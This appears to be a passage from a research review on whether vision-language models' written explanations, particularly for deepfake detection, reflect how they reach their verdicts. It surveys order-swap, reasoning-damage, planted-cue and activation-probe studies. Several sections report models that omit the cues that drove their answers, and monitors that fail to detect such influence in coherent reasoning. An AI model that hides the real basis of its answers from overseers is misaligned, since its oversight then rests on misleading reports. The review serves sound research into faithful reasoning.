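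Order made the largest difference to Qwen's score on contradictions, which was 27 points higher when it explained first. Its answer changed with the order for about 2,400 of the 5,720 contradictory pairs. LLaVA's score on the same pairs was 13 points lower when it explained first. Fine-tuning nearly closed both gaps, and afterwards both models scored slightly higher on every label when they answered first.

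### What agreement between the orders means

Liang and colleagues present the swap as a test of faithfulness. They argue that if an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, moving it before or after the answer should barely change the answer, and that large discrepancies mean the explanation has no causal role in the decision. By this standard, fine-tuning made Qwen's explanations of contradictions much more faithful, since agreement between the two orders rose from 58.1% to 93.5%.

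The inference doesn't hold, because Detector A would score 100% even though its explanation has no effect on its answers. If writing an explanation first helps a model reach its answer, removing that help should change some answers. On this reading, Qwen's low agreement before fine-tuning is evidence that its explanations affected its answers, and the later rise could mean that they no longer did. This is close to the paper's conclusion, where sensitivity to order is taken as a sign that explanations interact with the reasoning process.

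LLaVA's results on Winoground show that the consistency score can be badly misleading. When the task was to match the second caption to one of two images, LLaVA was right 0.8% of the time whether it explained first or answered first, and its answers in the two orders agreed 98.7% of the time. It almost always chose the first image, whatever the caption. An explanation that described the contents of that image would not have given the reason for the choice, which was the image's position. After fine-tuning, accuracy on this task rose to 50.5% with the explanation first and 65.0% with the answer first, and agreement fell to 52.5%. Judged by the consistency score, the biased model would seem far more faithful than the improved one.

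Accuracy also sets a minimum level of agreement. Two runs that each answer 90% of the same questions correctly must agree on at least 80% of them, however they reach their answers. Some of the rise in agreement after fine-tuning would therefore have happened even if the explanations had not changed.

The fine-tuning encouraged agreement too. Every training example appeared in both orders with the same answer and explanation, so the model learned to give the same answer regardless of order. For e-SNLI-VE and Winoground, Qwen was given the correct answer before it wrote the explanations, so they were justifications of a known answer even in the half of the training sequences where the explanation came first. A model that learns to imitate them may learn to settle on an answer first and then write an explanation that leads to it. Comparing final answers cannot reveal such an early decision,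 but probes of the model's hidden states can look for one.

Outputs that don't follow the instructions are a further problem. When Qwen explained first, it often replied that none of the options was right, or wrote out a caption instead of giving its label. Such outputs also affected the score in another Winoground task, where LLaVA had to choose between two captions for the second image. It was right 8.5% of the time in one order and 0.7% in the other. If every output had been one of the two captions, the runs could have disagreed on at most 9.2% of items, yet the reported agreement is only 63.2%. At least a quarter of the items must therefore include an output that did not count as either option. Formatting probably doesn't explain Qwen's large gap on contradictions, because Qwen did better when it explained first, even though such errors were more common in that order.

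A large difference between orders suggests that writing the explanation first matters, but it doesn't show why. The content of the explanation may have changed the answer. But a model that writes forty words first also does more computation before it answers, which could help whatever the words are. Testing the effect of the content requires editing the explanation while keeping the image the same. Liang and colleagues did something close to this when they gave both models the human-written explanations for A-OKVQA, and accuracy became nearly perfect. The models can evidently follow a text that points to the answer, but this doesn't show whether they follow their own explanations in the same way.

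In one A-OKVQA example, the question is what some orange vehicles at an airport are for, and the expected answer is "air traffic". Qwen chose "shuttle" in both orders, before and after fine-tuning, so it was consistent but wrong. LLaVA, as released, chose "air traffic" when it answered first. When it explained first, it wrote that the vehicles were probably shuttles or trucks and then chose "shuttle". After fine-tuning, it chose "air traffic" in both orders, which counts as a success under the consistency score. But in the answer-first run, its explanation described the vehicles as passenger shuttles.

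### A detector that learns to explain and then stops

Hopf and colleagues build the order of explanation and verdict into the training of their deepfake detector. The detector first learns to answer only "yes" or "no". In a second stage, it describes possible artifacts before each answer and is trained with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

For each training image, the model writes four responses. A response earns a reward for following the required format and another for correctness, *r* = 1 − |*l* − *p*|, where *l* is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine image, and *p* is the probability that the response gives to "fake". At first the format reward dominates. Once all four responses follow the format, only the correctness reward separates them, and the training compares each response with the others in its group:

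advantage = (*r* − mean of the four rewards) / (standard deviation of the four rewards)

Suppose the street photo is fake, and four responses put the probability that it is fake at 0.99, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.02. These are also their rewards, because *l* is 1. The advantages are about +0.86, +0.77, −0.41 and −1.22, so training makes the full text of the first two responses more likely and that of the other two less likely. If the first response wrongly cites a correct shadow as evidence of fakery, training reinforces that sentence along with the verdict.

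Researchers hope that flaws the model can describe will carry over to new kinds of fakes better than the pixel traces of one generator. Hopf and colleagues tested this by training their detector on fakes made from one collection of faces and testing it on fakes made from another. The best earlier detector had an average AUC of 89.85%. Theirs reached 93.34% after the first stage, before it had generated any explanations, and 93.95% after the second. Most of the improvement therefore came from the detector's design, which combines a specialist network with a general one.

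Those figures are from the first version of the paper. A later version averages six runs and reports two control experiments. One reverses the order in the second stage, so the model answers and then explains. In the other, the model has to leave the explanation empty.

| Second training stage | Average AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.32% | 0.44 |
| Explanation, then verdict | 93.50% | 0.42 |
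| Verdict, then explanation | 93.23% | 0.47 |
| Empty explanation, then verdict | 93.28% | 0.51 |

The averages fall in the order the researchers predicted, and explaining first beat the baselines in five of the six runs. They conclude that free-form explanations cause the improvement. But the gain over no second stage is now 0.18 points, less than half the typical variation between runs, and a fair coin would come up heads at least five times in six flips about 11% of the time. The effect also varied by type of fake. The second stage improved detection of faces made to copy another person's expressions from 90.28% to 91.30%, but slightly worsened detection of swapped faces, from 93.92% to 93.38%.

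All the models in the table gave one-word answers during testing, so any benefit from explaining came from training. When the detector wrote an explanation before answering, its AUC fell to 81.63%.

Hopf and colleagues attribute the fall to the near-certain probabilities that follow a written explanation. A detector that gives almost every image a score of 0% or 100% can't rank them finely, which lowers its AUC. If every score were exactly 0% or 100%, the AUC would be the average of the share of fakes the detector catches and the share of genuine images it clears. A low AUC could therefore come from coarse scores, worse verdicts or both, and the AUC alone can't distinguish them.

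Either way, this is strong evidence that the detector's verdicts don't need the text. Operators also have to choose between the one-word mode, which is more accurate, and the mode that explains before giving a verdict. If they use the one-word mode and then ask for an explanation in a separate run, that text played no part in the original verdict, even though the detector learned to explain first. If they use the explaining mode throughout, the text comes before the verdict, but the published one-word accuracy no longer applies.

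### Order and accuracy in other classifiers

Few other studies of image detectors isolate order in this way. Tan, Lan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Veritas* that most detectors built on vision-language models decide first and explain afterwards, or leave the decision to a separate vision model. They trained their own detector to reason before concluding, in a pattern based on how they think people examine a suspicious face: a quick judgement from a first impression, then one or two prominent features, then a conclusion. Harder images get extra steps of planning and self-reflection. If the model writes these steps in order, it starts with a provisional verdict, so most of the explanation is pre-hoc relative to the final verdict but post-hoc relative to the first one, unless the self-reflection step overturns that first verdict.

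More often, papers compare training with explanations to training without them. *REVEAL* (2025), which covers AI-generated images, includes an answer-first format among its training variants, but mainly found that training on reasoning improved detection significantly. *Toward Generalizable Forgery Detection and Reasoning* (2025) also found that a detector trained to give reasons was more accurate than one that learned only to write "This image is real" or "This image is fake". In *MedForge* (2026), which covers manipulated medical images, the versions without written reasons detected fakes best, though the full system was less than 0.2 percentage points behind. That detector was already right more than 99% of the time, so reasons could add almost nothing to its accuracy. None of these comparisons shows whether the verdict depended on the reasons, since explanations could improve a network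 during training without being used in its decisions, as with Hopf's detector.

Asking a trained model for an explanation can also lower its accuracy. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave four models a few labelled photos of flowers, pets, textures or everyday objects and asked them to classify a new photo. They kept the task the same but asked for increasingly formal explanations. Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% when the models had to set out their evidence in a formal logic.

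Accuracy with a plain written explanation was still about 93.6%, so ordinary sentences were not the problem. Much of the loss in the formal condition came from one model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%, while LLaMA 4 Scout improved slightly. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that developers haven't trained these models to produce formal logic while they classify. Their result reflects the difficulty of writing formal logic, and it gives little reason to expect that writing a sentence about a shadow would make a detector less accurate.

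Directly swapping the order on text tasks gives small and inconsistent differences. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) compared the two orders in two language models detecting deception in three datasets. Answering first was more accurate in five of the six comparisons, by up to 9.5 points, and explaining first was more accurate in the sixth, by about two points. The paper adopts the answer-first order partly for this reason, and says that it also makes the model's decisions easier to interpret. The accuracy figures don't support the claim about interpretability, since a label that comes first cannot depend on the reasoning after it.

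*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) swapped the order of explanation and verdict in three models that checked factual claims. Explaining first raised accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% for LLaMA 3.1 and from 86.2% to 89.0% for LLaDA, but lowered it from 89.5% to 88.0% for Qwen3. Unlike the other two, LLaDA is a diffusion model. It starts with a blank passage and fills in words at any position over many steps, so it need not produce the text in reading order. Even when the prompt asked for the justification first, LLaDA produced its verdict within the first few steps and filled in most of the justification later. The paper attributes this to the simplicity of a true-or-false task. Classifying an image as real or fake is also a two-way choice, so a diffusion-based image detector could print its reasons above a verdict it had already fixed.

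### Where answers and explanations get their information

The experiments described so far compare answers. *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2025) instead measures how much a model relies on the image when it answers and when it explains, both with the answer first and with the explanation first. It tests four vision-language models with seven billion parameters each.

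Their measure uses Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are pieces of the input, either words of the prompt or small patches of the image. The researchers hide random combinations of pieces and record how the probability of the model's output changes. A piece's Shapley value is the average change when it is added to the pieces already visible. An explanation has many tokens, so they calculate the values for each token, put them on a common scale and average them. They then add up the absolute values for all image patches, and do the same for the words. The image's share is its sum divided by the total. To keep the comparison fair, they use more and smaller patches when the text is longer.

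The table shows the average image share on VALSE and a similar test. In VALSE, the model has to pick the correct caption over one with an altered phrase.

| Model | Answer | Explanation after the answer | Explanation before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 12% | 29% | 36% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 4% | 15% | 25% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 9% | 13% | 16% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 13% | 15% | 16% |

All four models relied on the image more when explaining than when answering, and most when they explained first. But the effect of order depends on the task. On VQA, a set of open questions about photos, the image share of the explanations differed by at most two points between the orders, and for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral it was slightly lower when the explanation came first.

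The image can matter even when its share is low, since hiding the words of a question can make the task impossible in a way that hiding one image patch does not. But the contrast between answers and explanations is a warning sign. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would use the image little when answering, then rely on it to explain a decision it had already made. An explanation that draws heavily on the photo may describe it well, and so be better grounded, even though the answer came mostly from the wording of the question.

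They also calculated whether the same words and image patches mattered for the answer and for the explanation. The score is 1 if the patterns of contributions are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It should rise if explaining first brings the explanation closer to the basis of the answer. On VQA, explaining first lowered the score for three of the four models, including BakLLaVA, from 0.22 to 0.11, and mPLUG-Owl3, from 0.43 to 0.34. On VALSE, the order made almost no difference, and only mPLUG-Owl3, the newest model, had positive averages, 0.12 and 0.11 for the two orders.

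Parcalabescu and Frank call this self-consistency and avoid the word "faithfulness", because the score compares the influence of inputs and captures little of the model's internal workings. A model could rely on the same image patch for different reasons when it produces an answer and when it explains it.

They also edited explanations that three of the models had written before answering, and checked whether the answer changed. They cut the text short, inserted a mistake, replaced part of it with meaningless filler or rephrased it. If the answer depends on what the explanation means, rephrasing should change it much less often than the other edits. On VALSE it did not. BakLLaVA's answer changed in 36% of cases after a cut, 37% after filler and 37% after rephrasing. For LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral the figures were 45%, 43% and 43%, and for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna 51%, 52% and 52%. These models' answers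 were sensitive to changes to the text, but apparently not to whether its meaning survived. Without the rephrasing test, the filler result would have looked like good evidence that the models used their explanations.

Explaining first also made three of the models much less accurate on VQA. BakLLaVA fell from 72% to 31%, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna from 61% to 39% and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral from 39% to 26%, while mPLUG-Owl3, which dates from August 2024, lost only two points. The three older models seem to have been poor at reasoning about images in writing, which limits how far their results apply to newer detectors.

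### When the reasons change with the order

Order can also change which reasons a model gives. The clearest evidence comes from a study without images, *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025). The study gave a range of language models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. The models either reasoned before deciding or gave their reasons afterwards.

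Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, appealing to outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and eight were deontological, appealing to duties or principles such as protecting the vulnerable. The share of consequentialist reasons exceeded the share of deontological ones by 0.052 when the models reasoned first, which is almost an even split, and by 0.230 when they decided first. Given the same dilemmas, the same models therefore appealed more to outcomes when they gave their reasons after deciding.

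The order changed the models' decisions as well as their reasons. In dilemmas with groups of unequal size, the researchers scored how often a model saved the larger group, from 0 for never to 1 for always. The average was 0.792 when models reasoned first and 0.641 when they decided first. Some of the difference in reasons may therefore exist because the models were justifying different decisions, so it doesn't establish that one set of reasons is genuine and the other an afterthought. To isolate the effect on reasons, a study would have to compare only the cases in which both orders led to the same decision. The same applies to image detectors, since a detector that changes its verdict from "real" to "AI-generated" will naturally cite different features.

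Samway and colleagues argue that reasoning before a decision gives a more faithful picture than reasoning after it, though they say they can't establish causality. Across models, the types of reasons a model gave beforehand correlated more strongly with how often it saved the larger group than the types it gave afterwards. This shows that models which often mention numbers also tend to save more people, but not that mentioning numbers led to any particular choice.

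The shift was also odd because reasoning first made the models mention outcomes less overall but save more lives. One of the reasons most closely associated with saving the larger group was egalitarianism, which the study classes as deontological. The study's explanation is that valuing every life equally is grounds for saving five people over one. This is plausible, but it means the category of a stated reason is a poor guide to the decision it supports, even when the reason comes first.

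## Tests of whether the verdict was settled before the reasoning began

A detector may write about a bollard's shadow and then answer "AI-generated", even though that answer was settled before it wrote the first word. Swapping the order of explanation and verdict cannot reveal this, because the swap compares only finished answers. Researchers instead corrupt the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes, plant a cue in the input to see whether the reasoning mentions it, or try to predict the answer from the model's internal state before it writes anything. All of these methods were first used on text-only models, and the evidence from images is newer and more limited.

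### Damaging the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the tests that damage a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They gave a 175-billion-parameter language model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. They then made the model answer with none of the sentences in a sample, with only the first, with the first two, and so on.

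Suppose the detector writes one sentence each about the shadow, the cyclist's hands and the shop signs in the street photo, then a concluding sentence. If it answers "AI-generated" wherever this reasoning is cut off, even when none of it is left, the reasoning has not changed its answer. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post-hoc, because the model wrote it after the conclusion had become inevitable. It is still a pre-hoc explanation in the sense that the model wrote it before giving its answer.

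In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the original model's reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from that sentence. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

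To score each set of questions, the researchers plotted how often the damaged reasoning led to the original answer and measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means the damage never changed the answer, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the text.

| Questions | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
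| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed more than 60% of the model's answers on algebra questions, but under 10% on school science questions. On LogiQA, the answers depended heavily on the reasoning, even though it raised accuracy by only one point.

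Two further tests examined other ways the text could affect an answer. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computation from a longer output did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the exact wording did not carry hidden information. The older vision-language models that Parcalabescu and Frank tested did badly on a similar control, since rewording the reasoning changed their answers as often as cutting it did.

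Larger models generally depended less on their reasoning, and so did models given easier versions of an addition task. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Lanham et al.) nevertheless concludes that reasoning can be quite faithful for some combinations of task and model size.

### What a changed answer shows

Damaging the reasoning given to a model can change its answer even if the model relies mostly on a final line that states the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, damaged the last third of worked solutions to 300 school mathematics problems and gave them to a small language model. When the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, the damage lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed that line and kept the rest of the reasoning, the same kind of damage lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

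Garcia also gave models correct reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Models with about seven billion parameters almost always failed to give the right answer, but a model with 32 billion followed the wrong final line only about 1% of the time. When the models wrote their own reasoning, they had settled on an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. The smaller models could apparently work through a problem while writing but copied the last line when they read a finished solution, so a damage test on such a model mostly shows where the answer is written.

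The sample reasoning that Lanham and colleagues print also ends by naming the chosen option, so cutting its last sentence removes the answer. Their test with added mistakes is less affected, because the model rewrote everything after the mistake, including any final line. For an image detector, the remedy is to delete sentences that state the verdict, such as "this image is clearly synthetic", before testing whether the remarks about the shadow matter.

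Later work on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, found that cutting the chain short can give different results from corrupting it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tested several models, including smaller ones trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Cutting off the end of the reasoning did less harm than inserting a wrong value there, especially in the R1-trained models. The paper suggests that these models may continue the calculation internally after the text stops. They often copied a plausible wrong value when given one.

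### What an unchanged answer shows

An unchanged answer does not prove that the text had no effect, because an answer can have two sufficient causes. Suppose the street photo and the sentence about the shadow would each be enough to make the detector answer "AI-generated". Deleting the sentence would then leave the verdict unchanged, but replacing it with a claim that all the shadows agree might change it.

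*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats a shortcut from the prompt to the answer as the mark of unfaithful reasoning, and argues that tests should check whether the model needs the reasoning text to reach its answer. This standard makes sense for monitoring a model through its reasoning, since a model that doesn't need the text can leave it out. But it is strict for image classifiers, which nearly always keep access to the photo. A detector that looked at a shadow and described it correctly would fail the test if it would have given the same verdict without writing anything, even though its description may accurately state the cause.

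In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) ran the cutting test on 18 vision-language models. Twelve had ordinary training in following instructions, and six had extra training in reasoning. The questions covered mathematics, physics and school science, and all included pictures. After each step of reasoning, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each possible answer.

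The models often favoured their final answer, right or wrong, before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, and later steps mostly raised their confidence in it. On mathematics problems with diagrams, the accuracy of the Qwen models with ordinary training hardly changed as they received more of their own reasoning, while the reasoning-trained Qwen models improved steadily. On school science questions, most models were already accurate after very little reasoning.

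To test whether reasoning corrects a first guess, the researchers calculated a net gain, the share of wrong first answers that reasoning corrected minus the share of right ones that it overturned. A model that corrects 10 of 40 wrong answers and overturns 3 of 60 right ones has a net gain of 0.25 − 0.05, or 0.20. Reasoning-trained models had larger gains overall, but those from the Qwen family gained most when the problem was written out in words and least when all the information was in the image, as it usually is for a detector.

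### Planting a cue in the input

The second method changes the input rather than the reasoning. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced it for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added features to the prompt that should not affect the answer, such as a suggestion that a particular option was correct, or worked examples in which the correct option always came first. Models changed their answers to match and justified them with plausible arguments that didn't mention the added feature.

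Planting a cue follows similar logic to Siegel and colleagues' experiment with the inserted word "joyous". It has an advantage over damaging the text, because the researcher knows one cause of the answer. But it provides little evidence about when the model settled on its answer. Reasoning that omits the cue is incomplete whether the model settled on the answer in the first step or the last.

In 2025, Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models. Its researchers gave each model questions with and without a hint, then looked at the cases in which the model used the hint. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of the study, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These rates depend partly on which language model judges what counts as a mention, and R1's measured rate has been much higher with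 a newer judge.

Although the rates are low, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their counterparts without reasoning training. The only hints in that test were users' opinions, and it used a single set of exam questions.

### Cues in words and cues in pictures

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) extended the method to vision-language models. The main experiment used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera. A red box marked one object and a blue box marked the other.

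The researchers made two versions of each question, one with a cue pointing to the right answer and one with a cue pointing to the wrong answer. If the pillow was closer than the desk, for example, a written hint would point to the pillow in the first version and the desk in the second. They measured the cue's influence by the difference in accuracy between the versions. They kept only the cases where this difference was statistically significant, then examined the reasoning for questions that a model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one.

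They used three cues in the text and three roughly matching cues in the image:

| Cue in the text | Cue in the image |
|---|---|
| A hint written in the question | A hint written on the photo |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the options | The left-right position of the objects |

The language model GPT-4.1 then sorted the reasoning texts into three groups: those that presented the cue as a reason for the answer, those that mentioned it but gave it no role, and those that did not mention it. The researchers counted only the first group as faithful.

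Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, acknowledged cues far more often than the others. Ordinary models, and those that had learned to reason by imitating examples, effectively never did, however strongly the cues affected them. Even the models trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged cues in the image less often than cues in the text, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or which side an object was on.

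A lack of vocabulary can't explain why the models don't mention these cues, since "thicker" and "left" are ordinary words. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when it would pass as a reasonable basis for the answer, as a hint might but the thickness of a box would not. They say they have no theory to explain this pattern.

Two older photo collections provided a less artificial test. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background often indicates the answer. All the models acknowledged relying on the background at significant rates. In CelebA, the task is to say whether a celebrity has blond hair, which is more common among the women in the collection. The models' accuracy depended on gender, and many mentioned the person's gender, but none acknowledged using it to judge hair colour. Searching only for the word "woman" would therefore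 have wrongly suggested that they had acknowledged it.

These results are a bad sign for explanations of why an image was judged to be AI-generated. A detector that relies on compression history, or on the typical dimensions of one generator's output, uses a cue much more like the thick box than the written hint, because the cue is subtle, is in the image, and sounds like a bad reason. The experiments did not include detectors, and the study's models date from 2025 or earlier.

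Sánchez Villegas and colleagues found less difference between text and image hints. They used mathematics problems contained entirely in an image and added a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to either the text prompt or the image. For most hints, the location made little difference to how strongly the hint influenced the model or how easily another model could detect that influence from the reasoning. Both experiments are consistent with the idea that a hint's subtlety matters more than whether it is visual, though their results differ for plainly written hints.

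The same study shows that well-written reasoning can hide a cue. One monitor was told that there might be a hint, while another was asked only to judge whether the answer came mainly from the text or the image. The second monitor did fairly well with models that had ordinary training, because their short explanations often conflicted with the image. It did worse with reasoning-trained models, which worked the hint into a long, coherent description that looked like a reading of the diagram. Like the second monitor, someone auditing a detector usually doesn't know which cue to look for.

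Balasubramanian and colleagues also found reasoning that led towards one answer and then ended with another. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, but concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such contradictions were more common when a cue pointed to the wrong answer, so they can be a sign that something the reasoning didn't mention affected the answer. They appeared less often with the visual cues, where such a sign would be most useful.

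### Reading the answer before the first word

The third method is the most direct test of timing. As a network processes each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that predicts something from those numbers. If a probe can predict the final answer from the activations just before the reasoning starts, those activations already contain information about the answer.

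Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether text-only models settle on an answer before they begin reasoning. They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism or whether a statement about a sport is plausible. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the two averages as a direction in activation space.

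The further an activation lies along that direction, the more likely "yes" should be. On new questions, the probe reached an AUC above 0.9 for most tasks.

A probe can succeed by picking up information that the model never uses. Cox and colleagues therefore tested the direction by steering, which means they added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote, to push the model towards the opposite answer. The answer flipped in more than half of cases. Pushes of the same size in unrelated directions had much less effect, so the flips were probably not just the result of disrupting the model. A preprint of the study, with the same authors and almost the same abstract under another title, reports only that steering "often" flips answers. The two papers should count as one result. The flip rate probably varies a good deal between models and tasks.

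When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning usually went wrong too. The researchers describe two patterns. In confabulation, the model invents a false premise from which the answer follows. For example, one model normally answered "no" when asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, but when steered, it equated this with whistleblowing and approved. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Another model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected a statement saying the same thing.

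Another language model classified the faulty reasoning in a random sample of 200 responses. It found both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow in 108 responses, only false premises in 47, only a conclusion that didn't follow in 40, and neither fault in 5. When the same model classified the sample again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time, so the exact split is uncertain.

The steering results are not conclusive evidence of an early decision, because the researchers steered the model at every step after the prompt, including the step that produced the answer. Some answers may have flipped because the steering acted directly on the final word. Steering only during the reasoning would help separate this effect from that of an early decision, but the researchers left that test for later work.

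They also tried one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe was much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any task. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text itself. This fits the steady gains that Sánchez Villegas and colleagues saw in reasoning-trained Qwen models, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model and one steering method.

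Testing an image detector would take the same two steps. A researcher could record its activations after it has processed the street photo and the question, fit a probe that predicts "real" or "AI-generated" from them, and then push the activations toward the opposite verdict. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, ran a related experiment on four vision-language models, using pictures of simple shapes. They made pairs of images that differed only in the feature that decided the answer, such as which side had more dots, and copied the internal states for one image into the model while it processed the other.

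In the early and middle layers, this intervention moved the model's scores towards the other image's answer more often than a control did. At the last layer tested, it had no consistent effect, although some answers were still readable there. A successful probe on a detector would therefore show that the verdict was available early, but only an intervention could show that the detector used it.

### What an early leaning proves

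Lanham and colleagues write that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning which is not post-hoc can be unfaithful. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time without reasoning, so the reasoning text had almost no room to change its answers. A low score there shows that the questions were easy for the model, but it is little evidence of whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

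Cox and colleagues suggest that a model's answer forms early but remains open to revision. They replaced the model's reasoning with dots in one experiment and with an argument for the opposite answer in another. The dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually answer without the reasoning. The opposing argument changed between 52% and 78% of answers about anachronisms, and between 10% and 38% of answers about whether an action was socially acceptable.

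It is also not always a fault when a model disregards its own reasoning. If its first answer was right and it makes a mistake partway through the reasoning, returning to the first answer gives a better result. The user then gets a correct verdict with a misleading explanation, which is a problem only if they need the explanation.

The more troubling possibility is that an early leaning selects the evidence. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separate this from a failure to follow the reasoning. With *x* for the question, *b* for the model's initial leaning, *e* for its reasoning and *v* for its answer, they write:

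p(*e*, *v* | *x*, *b*) = p(*e* | *x*, *b*) × p(*v* | *x*, *e*, *b*)

The model's initial leaning can affect its reasoning (the first factor) or the answer it draws from that reasoning (the second). The researchers estimated this leaning from the probabilities the model gave each option when it answered directly, without reasoning first. They had four stronger language models read the reasoning and vote on which answer it supported. Comparing the voted answer with the direct answer shows whether the reasoning followed the leaning, and comparing it with the final answer shows whether the model followed its reasoning.

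In the main example, a seven-billion-parameter model answered common-sense questions. When it initially leaned strongly toward one option, it wrote shorter reasoning that focused on that option and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the answer the model would have given without it. As the model leaned more confidently toward wrong answers, its accuracy fell, but how often its final answer matched its reasoning changed much less. Most of the added errors therefore came from biased reasoning that the model then followed. The model more often failed to follow its reasoning when it had been unsure at the start.

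The evidence is correlational, and a direct answer is only a stand-in for whatever the model computes before it reasons. But the distinction exposes a gap in the damage tests. A detector would pass them if it wrote that a shadow was wrong whenever it picked up certain pixel traces, then relied on that sentence for its verdict, even though the traces had determined what it wrote. In the confabulations Cox and colleagues describe, the model's earlier computation likewise affects the verdict through the text, while in the non-entailed conclusions it bypasses the text.

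### Tasks that need reasoning, and judgements at a glance

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the model needs to reason at all. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and that otherwise a model can keep writing long after its answer is fixed. The summary of Anthropic's study limits its warning to settings like those in the study, where the tasks did not require written reasoning.

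Difficulty alone does not mean a model needs to reason its way to an answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that models in the study disclosed hints less often as the questions became more complex. A hint that supplies the answer removes the need to work it out, even when the question is hard. Similarly, a detector with access to a reliable shortcut, such as compression history, may not need to work through the visible evidence, even when that evidence is hard to interpret.

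Xu and colleagues directly measured how much models need reasoning to answer questions about images. Without written reasoning, their four models averaged between 87% and 91% on questions about one visual property, such as the colour of a marked shape or the position of one object relative to another, compared with 31% for guessing. The researchers then combined these judgements in one question, asking which side of a picture had more red circles among coloured and partly hidden shapes. Average accuracy without reasoning was 58.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. With reasoning it rose to 75.5%, although one of the four models got slightly worse.

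On the combined question, neither a probe nor a forced early answer was reliably right before the reasoning began, but both improved as the model wrote. The correct answer was still often available well before the model stopped. On two sets of more realistic questions, the researchers trained a small program to detect when the model was ready to answer and stop it there. This removed 79.1% and 74.5% of the reasoning and raised accuracy by about three points on each set. The later part of a long explanation can therefore be unnecessary for reaching the answer.

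Many image questions need no written reasoning. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that a small reasoning model could correctly answer 32.1% of 1,000 sampled questions without describing the image or reasoning about it. Most questions about whether a photo is real or fake probably don't need written reasoning either, since the detectors of Hopf and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues both work well with one-word answers.

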